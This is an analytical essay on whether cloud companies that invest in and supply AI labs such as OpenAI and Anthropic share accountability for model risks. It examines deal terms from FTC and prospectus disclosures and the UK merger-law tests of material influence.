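# Who answers for a frontier model's risks when an investor influences the lab without owning it

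## The deals, and what it means to be accountable for safety

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and training one takes very large amounts of computing power. The companies that develop these models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are called labs, although both are now large businesses. They rent much of their computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell access to their data centres as a service called the cloud. The three companies have also invested billions of dollars in the labs. A cloud investor is a company that both holds a financial stake in a lab and sells it computing power. It usually owns a minority of the lab and has no voting control.

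Suppose a lab releases a new model, and within a month a criminal group uses it to write software that shuts down the computers at forty hospitals. Patients die. A cloud company owns a fifth of the lab. It supplied most of the computing power used to train the model, which still runs in its data centres, but none of its employees approved the release. On almost any view, the lab has to answer for what happened. Does the cloud company have to answer too, and if so, for what?

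Whether the cloud company shares responsibility for the model's risks seems to depend on how much influence it had over the lab. Competition authorities have legal tests for this kind of influence and have applied them to these partnerships. It is less clear whether their findings can be used to answer a question about safety, because the authorities assess influence in order to protect competition.

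### Why labs need so much money

Compute is the industry's term for computing power, which for AI means mostly specialised chips in data centres. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, explain the technology in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). An ordinary processor does many kinds of work, while an AI chip performs a great number of calculations in parallel. A lab needs these chips for training, when it produces the model by running enormous quantities of data through it, and for inference, when the finished model generates responses for users. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on text equivalent to 112 million novels, by the FTC staff's rough estimate.

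Labs must also pay for the buildings, electricity, and cooling that chips need, and for networks fast enough to let many chips share one calculation. In April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that models at the time cost close to $1 billion each to train, and that he expected the cost to reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Labs accept such costs because more compute has generally produced better models. One of the cloud companies told the FTC that training compute had become the main limit on model quality across a broad range of tasks.

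Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public, discloses computing commitments of $637 billion, according to Fried (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and make no promise to stay, but its obligations run for years and include minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. In the first quarter of 2025, compute and infrastructure cost the company about two and a half times its revenue, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. By the second quarter of 2026 that had fallen to 48% of revenue, but Anthropic had by then raised $141.1 billion from investors. Few investors can provide as much money as such a business needs, and several of those who can are its suppliers.

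Unlike most investors, a cloud company can offer a lab both money and the compute the lab wants to spend it on. In a compute-for-equity deal, the cloud company invests cash in exchange for shares, or notes that may later convert into shares, and the lab promises to buy compute from it over a number of years. As the lab pays for the compute it uses to train and run its models, some of the invested money returns to the cloud company, which has made sales and still holds its stake. FTC staff call this flow of money "circular spending" and suggest that it may be one way for the investor to limit its possible losses.

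In April 2026 Amazon announced that it was investing $5 billion in Anthropic, and that Anthropic would spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technologies over ten years. Even if Amazon invests more later, much of that spending has to come from Anthropic's customers and other backers, so only part of the money Amazon receives will be money it invested. Amazon introduces its investment with the word "separately", while Anthropic lists it as one of three parts of a single agreement. This may only be a difference in drafting, but it matters for the question of influence, because an investor who offers money and chips as one package arguably has more bargaining power than one who happens to be a supplier as well.

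In *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia*, the economist Baker (2026) describes two effects of such investments. The money directly helps the lab pay for compute, and the backing of a huge, well-established company indirectly helps by making other investors more confident and more willing to invest. Baker reasonably sees nothing wrong with a major company investing in a promising startup that is also its customer. But the arrangement may make the lab dependent on the investor, which matters for responsibility. A lab that gets both its funding and its machines from one company has reasons to listen to that company, even if the company has no voting rights.

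### Merger control and influence without ownership

Merger control law protects competition by letting an authority review, and block or alter, one company's acquisition of control or influence over another. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces it. The CMA's *Merger Assessment Guidelines* (2026) describe competition as a process of rivalry in which firms try to win customers over time by offering them a better deal. This rivalry gives firms a reason to cut prices and improve what they sell, and a merger can remove that reason. The CMA therefore has to decide whether a deal will lead to a "substantial lessening of competition". The Enterprise Act 2002 does not define that phrase, and the CMA sets no fixed market-share threshold for it.

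Competition can lessen in several ways, and one of them closely fits AI. The CMA's *Mergers* (2025), a guide for businesses, explains that a merger may prevent other firms from buying a crucial input to their own products, which it calls input foreclosure. Compute is such an input. If the cloud company in the hospital case also rents chips to two competing labs, its one-fifth stake in the first lab means it gains when that lab wins customers from the other two. It may begin to offer those two fewer chips, or the same chips later and at a higher price. Their models would then become worse or more expensive for the people who use them.

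The cloud company doesn't need to own the lab at any point in this chain. Its share of the profits gives it the motive, and its place in the supply chain gives it the means. Other harms require some power over the target, but much less than a majority stake. If an authority could review only majority purchases, a company could buy 40% of a competitor, take two seats on its board and weaken the competition between them without any review. Merger law has closed this gap by making influence a ground for review. In the UK, a buyer need only acquire the ability to exercise "material influence" over the target, as the law firm Willkie (2026) explains, which is a lower threshold than the "decisive influence" many other regimes require.

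Companies have found new ways to get what they want from a startup without buying it. FTC staff discussed the cloud partnerships alongside another recent type of deal, in which a large technology company hires a startup's AI experts, licenses its technology and pays a fee. Neither arrangement changes who owns the startup, so a test based on a change of ownership would miss both.

In December 2023 the CMA asked for comments on whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI had created a "relevant merger situation", meaning the conditions a deal must meet before the authority may review it, and if so, whether the partnership could be expected to substantially lessen competition in a UK market (*Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, 2023). The CMA did not ask about the effects OpenAI's models might have on people.

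The CMA reads "quality" broadly, and its examples include a digital service's level of privacy and a product's sustainability. Safety is not among the examples, but it could plausibly count if customers choose between labs partly on how safe their models are. Even then, the CMA would ask whether the deal weakens the labs' competition over safety. If two labs competed as hard as ever and both released dangerous models, a merger authority would have no ground to object. As remedies, the CMA can accept the sale of part of a business or a promise of certain conduct, and as a last resort it can block or unwind a deal, but it does not compensate people injured by a product.

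Merger review is prospective and depends on what the investor would be able to do, which affects how its tests can be used in other fields. A rule that makes a company responsible for having the power to influence, whether or not it uses that power, is a capacity test. Under a participation test, a company is responsible only for influence it actually exercised over the harmful activity. In the hospital case, if the cloud company could have made the lab delay the release but never raised the subject, it would be responsible under a capacity test but not under a participation test.

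### What it can mean to answer for a model

People who agree that a cloud investor should be "responsible" may mean quite different things. Safety accountability means having to answer for a model's risks, and the law can impose it in at least four ways.

Regulatory duties set out what a company must do before anything has gone wrong. A statute might, for example, require a lab to test before release whether its model helps people make biological weapons. Liability applies after the event and shifts the cost of the harm, as when a court orders a carmaker to compensate a driver whose brakes failed because of a design defect. A duty to supervise makes a company answerable for how well it watched over somebody else. US regulators, for instance, can penalise a brokerage that failed to supervise an employee who cheated its clients. A duty to disclose requires a company only to provide information.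 The FTC relied on one in January 2024 when it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions about their partnerships.

Those orders were more relevant to safety than the merger question is. The FTC can demand such answers without any specific law enforcement purpose. Among other things, it asked about governance and oversight rights, the topics of regular meetings, and decisions on new product releases. Whether and when to release a model is a safety decision, meaning a choice about training, testing, securing, releasing, restricting or withdrawing a model that changes its risk to others. Although the FTC was not studying safety, an authority that wanted to know whether a cloud investor influences safety decisions would have to ask much the same questions.

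The four duties need not fall on the same company. In the hospital case, a statute might place the duty to test on the lab alone, because the lab developed the model. The hospitals might sue both the lab and the company that sold them a security product containing the model. A duty to supervise would fall on whoever had both the right and the means to watch over the lab, which could be its own board or a parent company if it had one. An owner of a fifth of the shares might have neither the right nor the means. A regulator could demand documents from every company involved, including those that did nothing wrong and will never pay anything.

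Disclosure is the clearest example of how duties concerning one relationship can be divided between the parties. Anthropic and most of the companies that fund, supply or host it file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with what those companies had filed during the year. It counted eighteen ties, treating Google's shareholding and its cloud contract, for instance, as two. Both sides named four of the ties, only Anthropic named eight, only the other company named four, and neither side named the remaining two. This is an advisory firm's own count and covers only financial reporting, but it means that a reader with just one company's filings would miss a good part of the network. The filings also differ in content. Fried reported that Anthropic warns prospective shareholders in its prospectus,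 where the lab had to describe the risks of its own business, that its product poses existential risks to humanity.

The same degree of influence may therefore be enough for one of these duties and far too little for another. A minority investor would have to do some paperwork to disclose what it discussed with a lab, whereas having to pay for forty hospitals could cost it more than it ever invested.

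### Investor, supplier, licensee, reseller

The cloud company in the hospital case has so far been an investor and a supplier. Real cloud companies often do more, and we can hold them accountable for some of what they do without a theory of how they influence the lab.

Amazon's April 2026 announcement describes four roles it has in relation to Anthropic. It is an investor. It supplies compute, and Anthropic calls it its primary training and cloud provider. It is a licensee, using Claude to power features of its own products Amazon Connect, Kiro and Amazon Quick. It is also a reseller, since more than 100,000 organisations run Claude through Amazon Bedrock, which offers customers a selection of models. Rijo notes that Google also holds a stake in Anthropic, supplies it with compute and resells its models.

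A licensee makes its own decisions about the model. Suppose the cloud company builds the lab's model into an assistant for hospital staff. The company chooses to use the model for this purpose, and it decides which records and systems the assistant can reach, what warnings the staff see, and when to switch the assistant off. If the assistant gives a nurse a lethal dosage, an injured family can point to those choices, and their complaint is the same whether the company owns a fifth of the lab or none of it. A reseller decides less, but it still decides which models to list, which customers to admit, what misuse to look for, and whether to withdraw a model after a warning. It can answer for each of those decisions directly. How much the law should demand of licensees and resellers is a serious question, but it doesn't depend on cloud companies investing in labs.

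Only the investor and the compute supplier raise the problem of influence without ownership. Providing money or chips helps make the model possible, but it doesn't by itself determine how the lab tests the model or when the lab releases it. A cloud company in either role can be held accountable for those decisions only if it took part in them, or if it could have changed them and the law expects it to have tried.

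The line is not always clear. A compute supplier runs the data centres that hold a model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs, which a thief would need to copy it), so it answers for its own security and staff as any custodian would. Reselling can also add to an investor's influence over a lab. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Fried, and a lab will hesitate to quarrel with a shareholder that brings in so many of its customers. That influence is separate from whatever responsibility the investor has for its own conduct as a seller.

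Being both a shareholder and a supplier probably matters more than being either alone. A shareholder that thinks a release is reckless can complain, and can sell its shares if it finds a buyer. A supplier with no stake can enforce its contract but otherwise has little reason to care what the lab does with the machines. A cloud investor has a reason to care and may also be able to influence the lab, though how much depends on its contracts.

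## What cloud companies get in return for investing in AI labs

Cloud companies and labs keep most of their contracts secret, but two sets of documents have made some of the terms public. The FTC used its legal powers to obtain the companies' internal papers for its January 2025 staff study. In October and November 2026, Anthropic published details of its contracts in filings required to sell shares to the public. OpenAI has made no such filing, so outsiders know its terms mainly from what it and its investors choose to announce.

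A contract term can influence a lab by letting the investor change what the lab does, or by giving the lab a reason to change course on its own. For safety, the direction of that influence matters as much as its strength. A term that rewards a lab for selling models sooner works against one that lets an investor delay a release. Some terms only keep the investor informed.

### The FTC study and the dissent

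In January 2024, the FTC ordered five companies to answer its questions, and they supplied information until September of that year. FTC staff used it to study Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. According to press reports and company statements, Microsoft had by then invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion.

The study's strength is that staff had access to internal papers, but the public sees little of them. Staff had to protect trade secrets, so they blacked out passages and often wrote that "at least one" partnership contained a term without saying which. The study is therefore good evidence that such terms exist, but much weaker evidence of how far a particular company can influence a particular lab.

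Two FTC commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the study but objected to the part about how the partnerships might affect competition. Staff wrote there that a cloud company might, for example, give its partner's rivals less access to chips or use the lab's confidential information to build competing models. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called this speculation. The study had taken less than a year and covered only three deals, and staff had written that analyzing the effects on competition was beyond its scope. He advised readers to skip that part or read it with "tremendous skepticism".

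Ferguson is right that we can't tell from three contracts where an industry is going. But his objection doesn't apply to the staff's description of the contracts, which he thought added valuable insights. We need that description to judge influence.

### Shares, notes and a cut of the revenue

Equity gives the investor a share in the lab's value and usually voting rights, although Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic are non-voting. A shareholder without votes can still influence a lab that expects to need more money, because the shareholder decides whether to invest again. A large stake could lead an investor to encourage either growth or caution, since the investor gains when the lab grows and loses when a disaster ruins the lab's reputation.

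Money lent through a convertible note doesn't count as a shareholding until the note converts, so a list of shareholders can understate how much an investor stands to gain.

Under a revenue share, the investor receives part of what the lab earns from sales. Press reports describe such agreements in all three partnerships, and in some cases the investor's share includes sales through the lab's own application programming interface (API), which customers' software uses to send requests to a model. A revenue share rewards speed more clearly than equity does. A month's delay in releasing a model costs the investor a month of payments, whereas the cost of a lawsuit comes out of the lab's profits, which don't affect those payments.

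### Advice, notice and board seats

According to FTC staff, at least one of the partnerships let the cloud company's executives advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Staff said the companies had used these rights to different degrees.

Suppose the cloud company in the hospital case had a right to two weeks' notice of any release. Its engineers could have tried the model, found that it wrote dangerous software and told the lab to wait. The lab could still have released it. Notice gives an investor the chance to object, but the objection will influence the lab only if the investor has something the lab needs. If the investor received a warning sign, it will also be harder for it to claim ignorance afterwards.

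A board seat gives an investor more influence than an observer seat, because directors vote on major decisions, while observers can only attend and speak. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, when it gave up the seat while competition authorities were examining the partnership. A company spokesperson said that Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI, and that regular meetings with stakeholders would help strengthen collaboration on safety and security. The departure was presumably welcome to people worried about competition, but it was less clearly good for safety, because an observer is an outsider who can ask awkward questions before a decision is final.

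Investors also learn a great deal outside the boardroom. One cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue trends, and another document described a partnership as a "crystal ball" for the future needs of AI infrastructure. This information helps a cloud company plan its data centres but is of little use in judging whether a model is dangerous. The exchange of staff may matter more. At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other's teams, and one respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on knowledge of the technology. An engineer who spends most of the week with a lab's training team is more likely to notice a worrying capability than an executive who attends a quarterly meeting, though whether the engineer's employer would then have to act is a separate question.

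### Compute contracts and circular spending

In return for the investments, labs promised to buy compute from the cloud companies. According to public reports that FTC staff collected, Anthropic had committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google, more than Google had invested in it. It had also committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon, not counting anything it promised after Amazon's second $4 billion investment. The reports described OpenAI's commitment only as "billions".

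One of the companies said publicly that investing and selling were separate and handled by different teams. But in internal papers, one cloud company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for a partnership. Staff concluded that several of the companies may have seen investing and selling as linked.

The investor can recover more than the money that comes back through circular spending. One cloud company reasoned that if its partner ran out of money, it could sell the computing capacity to another customer or use it itself. Such an investor would lose less from the lab's failure than the size of its investment suggests, and perhaps has less reason to watch the lab closely.

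Some newer contracts take circular spending further. Broadcom, a chip company, leases equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent, so it is lending Anthropic the price of Broadcom's own product. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt, and that the contract forbids paying out any of the money in cash, so it never leaves Broadcom.

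A compute contract can give a lab a reason to release models, because a lab that has promised to pay a fixed amount needs sales to cover the bill. The contract can also delay the lab's next training run if the supplier, which controls the machines, delivers them late.

### Exclusivity, parity and licences

An exclusive cloud provider is the only one the lab may use. OpenAI named Microsoft its exclusive provider in 2019 and reaffirmed this in 2023. A lab with an exclusive provider can't train or run its models if that provider fails to supply enough capacity, and it can't credibly threaten to leave. A right of first refusal is weaker because the lab may get new capacity elsewhere, though only after its partner has had the chance to provide it. Microsoft accepted this weaker right in January 2025 and gave it up in October.

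A lab can also come to depend on a supplier for technical reasons, because engineers adapt its software to a particular kind of chip and moving to another kind takes time. At least one cloud company saw its partnership partly as a way to keep a major lab from training its models only on a competitor's chips.

The term in the FTC study that bears most directly on safety decisions is a parity clause. In at least one partnership, the lab in effect had to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those it offered through its own API, and it couldn't release a new model itself before launching it on that cloud. The purpose was commercial, since customers who can get a better model directly from the lab have less reason to buy through the cloud. One cloud company wrote that receiving models and updates at the same time was its "core ask".

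If the cloud company takes a month to check each model before listing it, the parity clause could delay the whole release by a month. That would be close to a temporary veto, unless the contract also obliges the cloud company to launch promptly. But the same clause could make a careful release harder. A lab may want to offer a risky model only through its own service at first, where it can watch for misuse and switch the model off quickly, but it may have to put the model on its partner's cloud the same day.

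FTC staff found that multiple partnerships also gave cloud companies access to core technology such as models and training methods, sometimes with rights to test or sell it. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed the lab's chief executive, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Microsoft had all the rights it needed to continue if OpenAI disappeared. "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data," he added. A licence to OpenAI's technology doesn't let Microsoft tell the lab what to do, but it reduces what OpenAI could achieve by stopping. If the lab decided that a line of research was too dangerous, a licensee with the same technology might be able to carry on.

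### Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI

OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025 and signed new terms with Microsoft. Microsoft held about 27% of the company afterwards, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

The new terms also covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines roughly as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's licence had originally excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the lab had reached it. The board could have cut OpenAI's largest investor off from its most valuable technology by declaring AGI, and Microsoft would have had a strong reason to dispute that decision. Under the October terms, a panel of independent experts would have to verify any claim that OpenAI had reached AGI. Some of Microsoft's rights, including its share of OpenAI's revenue,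 would last until the panel verified the claim.

In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI removed the AGI clause from their contract. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can license the same technology to others. Both changes make the relationship looser and more predictable. Removing the AGI clause has mixed effects on safety. Neither company now has a large financial stake in how experts classify a model, which should make honest assessment easier. But independent experts have also lost the formal reason the contract gave them to examine how capable OpenAI's systems had become.

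Microsoft is no longer OpenAI's only large cloud investor, since Amazon announced in February 2026 that it would invest up to $50 billion. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts Amazon's compute contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic together at $248 billion. Subtracting the minimum that Anthropic owes leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI. This figure is rough because AIStockWire counts some contracts at their maximum value. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how much of the spending OpenAI could avoid.

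Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Microsoft, which also backs OpenAI, now owns a small stake in Anthropic. OpenAI therefore has more than one rich backer, which probably weakens each investor's influence over it. The investors also have less reason to want one lab to hold back if its customers would just go to another, though a company that profits from both labs might care less which one wins.

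### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Amazon and Google hold a class of Anthropic shares that carries the same economic rights as ordinary shares but no votes, except where the law requires them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus filed on 26 October, describes the holders of this class as primarily strategic business partners. The shares generally become voting shares if a holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. The founders and a trust hold most of the power over the board.

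Amazon would own 14.6% of Anthropic after the share sale and Google 13.4%, according to the final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, including $10 billion that Google paid for shares alongside the public sale. Anthropic (2026) later announced that the banks running the sale had bought all the extra shares they were entitled to, which lowers the two stakes to about 14.5% and 13.3%.

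Amazon holds Anthropic convertible notes that it bought for $6.2 billion. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that they convert into 1.84 billion shares, worth about $152.8 billion at the sale price. Only about 293 million of those shares could be issued at the sale, because the contract caps Amazon's ownership at 12%. The rest can be issued at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. If every note were converted, Amazon would own 23.6% of Anthropic.

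Amazon owns more than 14% despite a 12% cap, possibly because the contract measures the cap against a larger number of shares, including some that Anthropic has yet to issue. If the conversion brought Amazon exactly to the cap, that number would be about 16.1 billion, compared with the 13.2 billion shares in existence when the prospectus came out. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Amazon can waive its cap, and that Google can waive a similar one of 14.99%. Amazon chose not to waive its cap for the share sale.

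The compute commitments have grown much faster than the investments. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments in the amended prospectus of 2 November: $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by June 2033. Google's minimum had been about $114.5 billion a week earlier, and the final prospectus raised Microsoft's to $47.2 billion. Anthropic can end the contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them, although it can also cancel parts of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft fails to deliver.

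By 10 November, Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9 billion, most of it for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The minimum payments to the three cloud investors make up roughly 31% of that. Early counts, such as Fried's $637 billion, turned out to be low; the October filing had left the totals in its table of commitments blank. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion between 2028 and 2031 for capacity using Google's chips. It leaves this out of its table because the amount depends on several conditions.

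Circular spending explains less than it did in 2024, since Anthropic's minimum payment to Amazon is about six times what Amazon has invested. The payments Anthropic owes now give cloud companies more influence than circular spending does. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from October 2026, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. If the lab held back its best model for six months because of a safety problem, it would still owe the same minimum payments even if its sales fell.

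Still, the pressure is easy to exaggerate. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it received anything from the public sale. It could also use spare chips for research during a delay, so the money spent on them wouldn't be wasted. Anthropic could probably afford a short pause, but a long pause, or a pause at a lab with less cash, would be much harder.

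### Money that depends on targets

Investors provide some of their money only when Anthropic reaches agreed targets. Under a March 2026 agreement, Google bought $10 billion of shares and promised up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. Anthropic's access to this money depends partly on its revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer the funding tied to those revenue targets. The amount available falls by up to $10 billion if Google buys shares alongside the public sale. Google used that option in full, so about $10 billion should remain.

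Under an April 2026 agreement, Amazon will invest up to $15 billion more in Anthropic, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. Anthropic gets this capacity through its commercial agreements with Amazon, so Amazon invests more as Anthropic buys more from it.

These terms can affect when a model is released even if neither investor mentions release dates. For example, Anthropic's safety team might want to delay a model, and the finance team might reply that without it the company will miss a revenue target and lose access to several billion dollars. Google's contract would have strengthened the finance team's case, even though Google hadn't asked for anything and might not know about the argument. Under a participation test, it would be hard to call this influence over the release, because nobody at Google took part in the decision.

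The strength of the effect depends on how hard the targets are to meet. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the revenue targets, which suggests they have put little pressure on it so far. They would begin to matter if sales slowed, which a safety problem might cause. Outsiders can't check how hard the targets are because, as Rijo notes, Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets tied to Google's money and the capacity units tied to Amazon's when it published the contracts. A safety regulator would want to see those numbers before deciding how much the funding matters.

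### Which levers could stop a release

Most of these terms reward a lab for growing, and few give an investor any way to stop it. None of the published terms lets a cloud investor forbid a release, though the parity clause or late chip deliveries could delay one. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may put their own computing needs first, or those of other customers, including competitors in which they have invested. However, a supplier that deliberately withheld promised capacity could be in serious breach, which would free Anthropic from the minimum payments and put more than $100 billion of the supplier's sales at risk.

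A supplier can restrain a lab more effectively when either side can cancel their contract. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on capacity from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Zinner reports that either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. SpaceXAI could then withdraw capacity worth about $3.1 billion a month, whether or not it owned any Anthropic shares.

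The table below compares the four main investment deals. "Possible" marks a term that FTC staff found in at least one of the three partnerships they studied, without saying which. Where the table shows a dash, the contract may still include the term, because much of these contracts is secret.

| Lever | Likely effect on the lab | Microsoft–OpenAI | Amazon–OpenAI | Amazon–Anthropic | Google–Anthropic |
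|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity and convertible notes | Mixed: rewards growth, but a disaster costs the investor too | About 27% in October 2025 | Up to $50bn announced | About 14.5%, no votes; 23.6% if all notes convert | About 13.3%, no votes |
| Revenue share | Rewards speed | Reported | — | Reported | Reported |
| Funding tied to targets | Rewards speed | — | — | Up to $15bn, tied to compute capacity | About $10bn left, partly tied to revenue |
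| Compute commitments | Reward speed; late delivery could slow the lab | $250bn agreed in October 2025 | Roughly $138bn | At least $110bn | At least $121.3bn |
| Exclusivity or first refusal | Could slow or stop the lab | Exclusive from 2019; first refusal ended in October 2025 | — | Possible | Possible |
| Release parity | Could slow a release, or prevent a gradual one | Possible | — | Possible | Possible |
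| Licence to the technology | Brings information; others may continue if the lab stops | Non-exclusive, to 2032 | — | Possible | Possible |
| Consultation and advance notice | Brings information and a chance to object | Possible | — | Possible | Possible |
| Board observer | Brings information and a chance to object | Until July 2024 | — | — | — |
| Financial data and shared staff | Brings information | Possible | — | Possible | Possible |

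## Material influence and the other levels of control in merger law

The cloud company in the hospital case owns a fifth of the lab, which is too little to outvote the other shareholders. It may still have a form of control under UK merger law, which recognises three levels of control. An investor can sometimes reach the lowest level without holding any votes.

### The three levels of control

Section 26 of the Enterprise Act 2002, in *Part 3 Mergers*, covers businesses that come under common ownership or common control. A person can count as controlling a company without owning most of it, if they are able to control or "materially to influence" its policy. The Act doesn't define these words further, so companies and their lawyers rely on guidance that the CMA last revised in December 2025.

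An investor has material influence over a company when it can materially influence the company's policy but not determine it. It has de facto control when it can in practice determine that policy without a majority of the votes. A controlling interest generally means more than half of the votes.

An investor with 40% of the votes in a company probably has de facto control if shareholders usually cast only 75% of the votes at meetings, because more than half of the votes cast are then its own. The CMA thinks an investor may also have de facto control if its knowledge of the industry leads others to follow its advice more than its shareholding would seem to justify. It admits that no "bright line" separates the evidence for de facto control from that for material influence.

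Only one shareholder can have a controlling interest, but several investors can have material influence over the same company, even if another shareholder owns most of it. Two cloud investors could both have material influence over a lab whose founders hold a majority of the votes. A finding that one investor has material influence would therefore be little help in dividing responsibility among the two investors and the founders.

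### What "policy" means

The CMA uses "policy" to mean whatever governs the company's behaviour in the marketplace, including commercial objectives, strategic direction, budgets, business plans, major investments and the appointment of senior managers. An investor with influence over these matters can align the company's commercial policy with its own aims.

An investor can have material influence over a company without any say in its day-to-day running. The CMA only has to show that the investor could use its influence, not that it ever has.

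In the hospital case, the cloud company would have influence over policy if it could affect the lab's choice of chief executive or its plans to build data centres. The release of a major model is probably a strategic commercial decision too, since it determines what the lab can sell. But the choice of safety tests in the week before the release probably isn't one, unless the tests are expensive enough to affect the lab's budget or long enough to delay the launch. The CMA could find that the cloud company had material influence without learning anything about those tests.

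### Votes and the BSkyB case

Shareholders in a UK company make most decisions by a simple majority, but a special resolution needs 75% of the votes cast, so anyone with more than 25% can block one. Companies often need special resolutions for important commercial steps, such as raising money for a new venture or selling major assets. The CMA is therefore likely to treat a share of more than 25% as material influence, even if one other shareholder owns all the rest.

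The CMA is unlikely to find that a stake below 25% gives material influence unless other factors also suggest it. It may examine a stake below 15% if those factors are strong, but it has rarely found material influence at that level.

British Sky Broadcasting (BSkyB), a satellite television company, bought 17.9% of its rival ITV, a stake between these two figures. In 2007 the Competition Commission, one of the CMA's predecessors, found that this stake gave BSkyB material influence over ITV. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *The revolution will be consulted upon beforehand* (2025) cites the case as an example of how far the test reaches. Blocking a special resolution takes more than a quarter of the votes cast, so BSkyB could not be sure of blocking one if every shareholder voted. In practice many shareholders don't vote, and a holder of 17.9% has more than a quarter of the votes cast whenever turnout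 is below 71.6%.

The CMA now estimates turnout from recent shareholder meetings, such as those from the past three years, and may add the votes of other shareholders likely to side with the investor. It also considers who the investor is. Other ITV shareholders might have listened to BSkyB because it knew the television business, whereas a pension fund with the same stake would have had less authority on programming or technology. The government ordered BSkyB to reduce its stake below 7.5%.

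If the cloud company's 20% stake in the hospital case carries full voting rights, the company could block special resolutions at any turnout below 80%. That would probably be enough for material influence, especially as the company understands AI better than most shareholders do. It still couldn't stop the lab from releasing the dangerous model unless the release needed a special resolution.

In BSkyB's case, a government minister could also intervene on grounds other than competition. Ministers have this power when a merger affects the range of media owners, the stability of the financial system, or the UK's ability to deal with public health emergencies. AI safety isn't one of these grounds, but the Secretary of State can add new ones by statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation.

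### Board seats and the Deliveroo case

An investor can also gain material influence through the board. The CMA considers how many directors the investor appoints, which decisions the board takes, and how much the other directors are likely to value the investor's expertise. One director or one observer is unlikely to be enough unless the investor also has a substantial shareholding or the company depends on the investor in some other way. A right to appoint a director counts even if the investor hasn't used it.

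Amazon's investment in Deliveroo, a food delivery company, combined several of these factors. Amazon led a funding round in 2019 that gave it about 16% of Deliveroo and the right to appoint a director. The CMA found material influence in 2020, based on Amazon's shareholding, its board seat, and the weight its views would carry because of its experience in online retail and delivery.

The CMA then cleared Amazon's investment in Deliveroo because it concluded that a stake of this size would not substantially lessen competition between the two companies. Amazon's influence was enough to allow a review but did not justify a remedy. The same could happen with a lab, so a finding of material influence doesn't mean that the investor has done anything wrong or that its influence is harmful.

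The CMA gives almost no weight to the rights minority investors commonly have to receive certain information about the company, sell their shares, and claim some of its assets if it closes. It regards these as ordinary protection for the investor's money. A cloud investor that only receives a lab's accounts therefore doesn't have material influence, even if it finds them useful.

### Supply contracts and loans

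The most important factors for a cloud investor are often its contracts with the lab rather than its shareholder votes or board seats. According to the CMA, a supply contract may give a supplier material influence if the customer has to buy all or much of an important input from it, cannot readily get that input elsewhere, and faces a threat that the supplier will withdraw it unless the customer follows a particular commercial policy. A contract may also give the supplier influence by requiring its consent to strategic decisions, such as how the customer sells its products or whom the customer works with.

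A supplier's threat to cut off a lab's compute has to be credible. A lab may rent nearly all its chips from one company, but if that company has promised to supply them for ten years, it can't lawfully switch them off because it dislikes the lab's prices. SpaceXAI could make such a threat more easily because it will be able to cancel its contract with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, although it supplies only part of Anthropic's compute.

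Money can create the same dependence. A lender might threaten to withdraw a loan if the company chose a strategy the lender disliked, or negotiate vetoes well beyond those needed to protect its loan. Following its reviews of AI partnerships, the CMA also recognises that a lab may depend so heavily on an investor's money that the investor can influence it through regular meetings with senior managers, without any formal rights.

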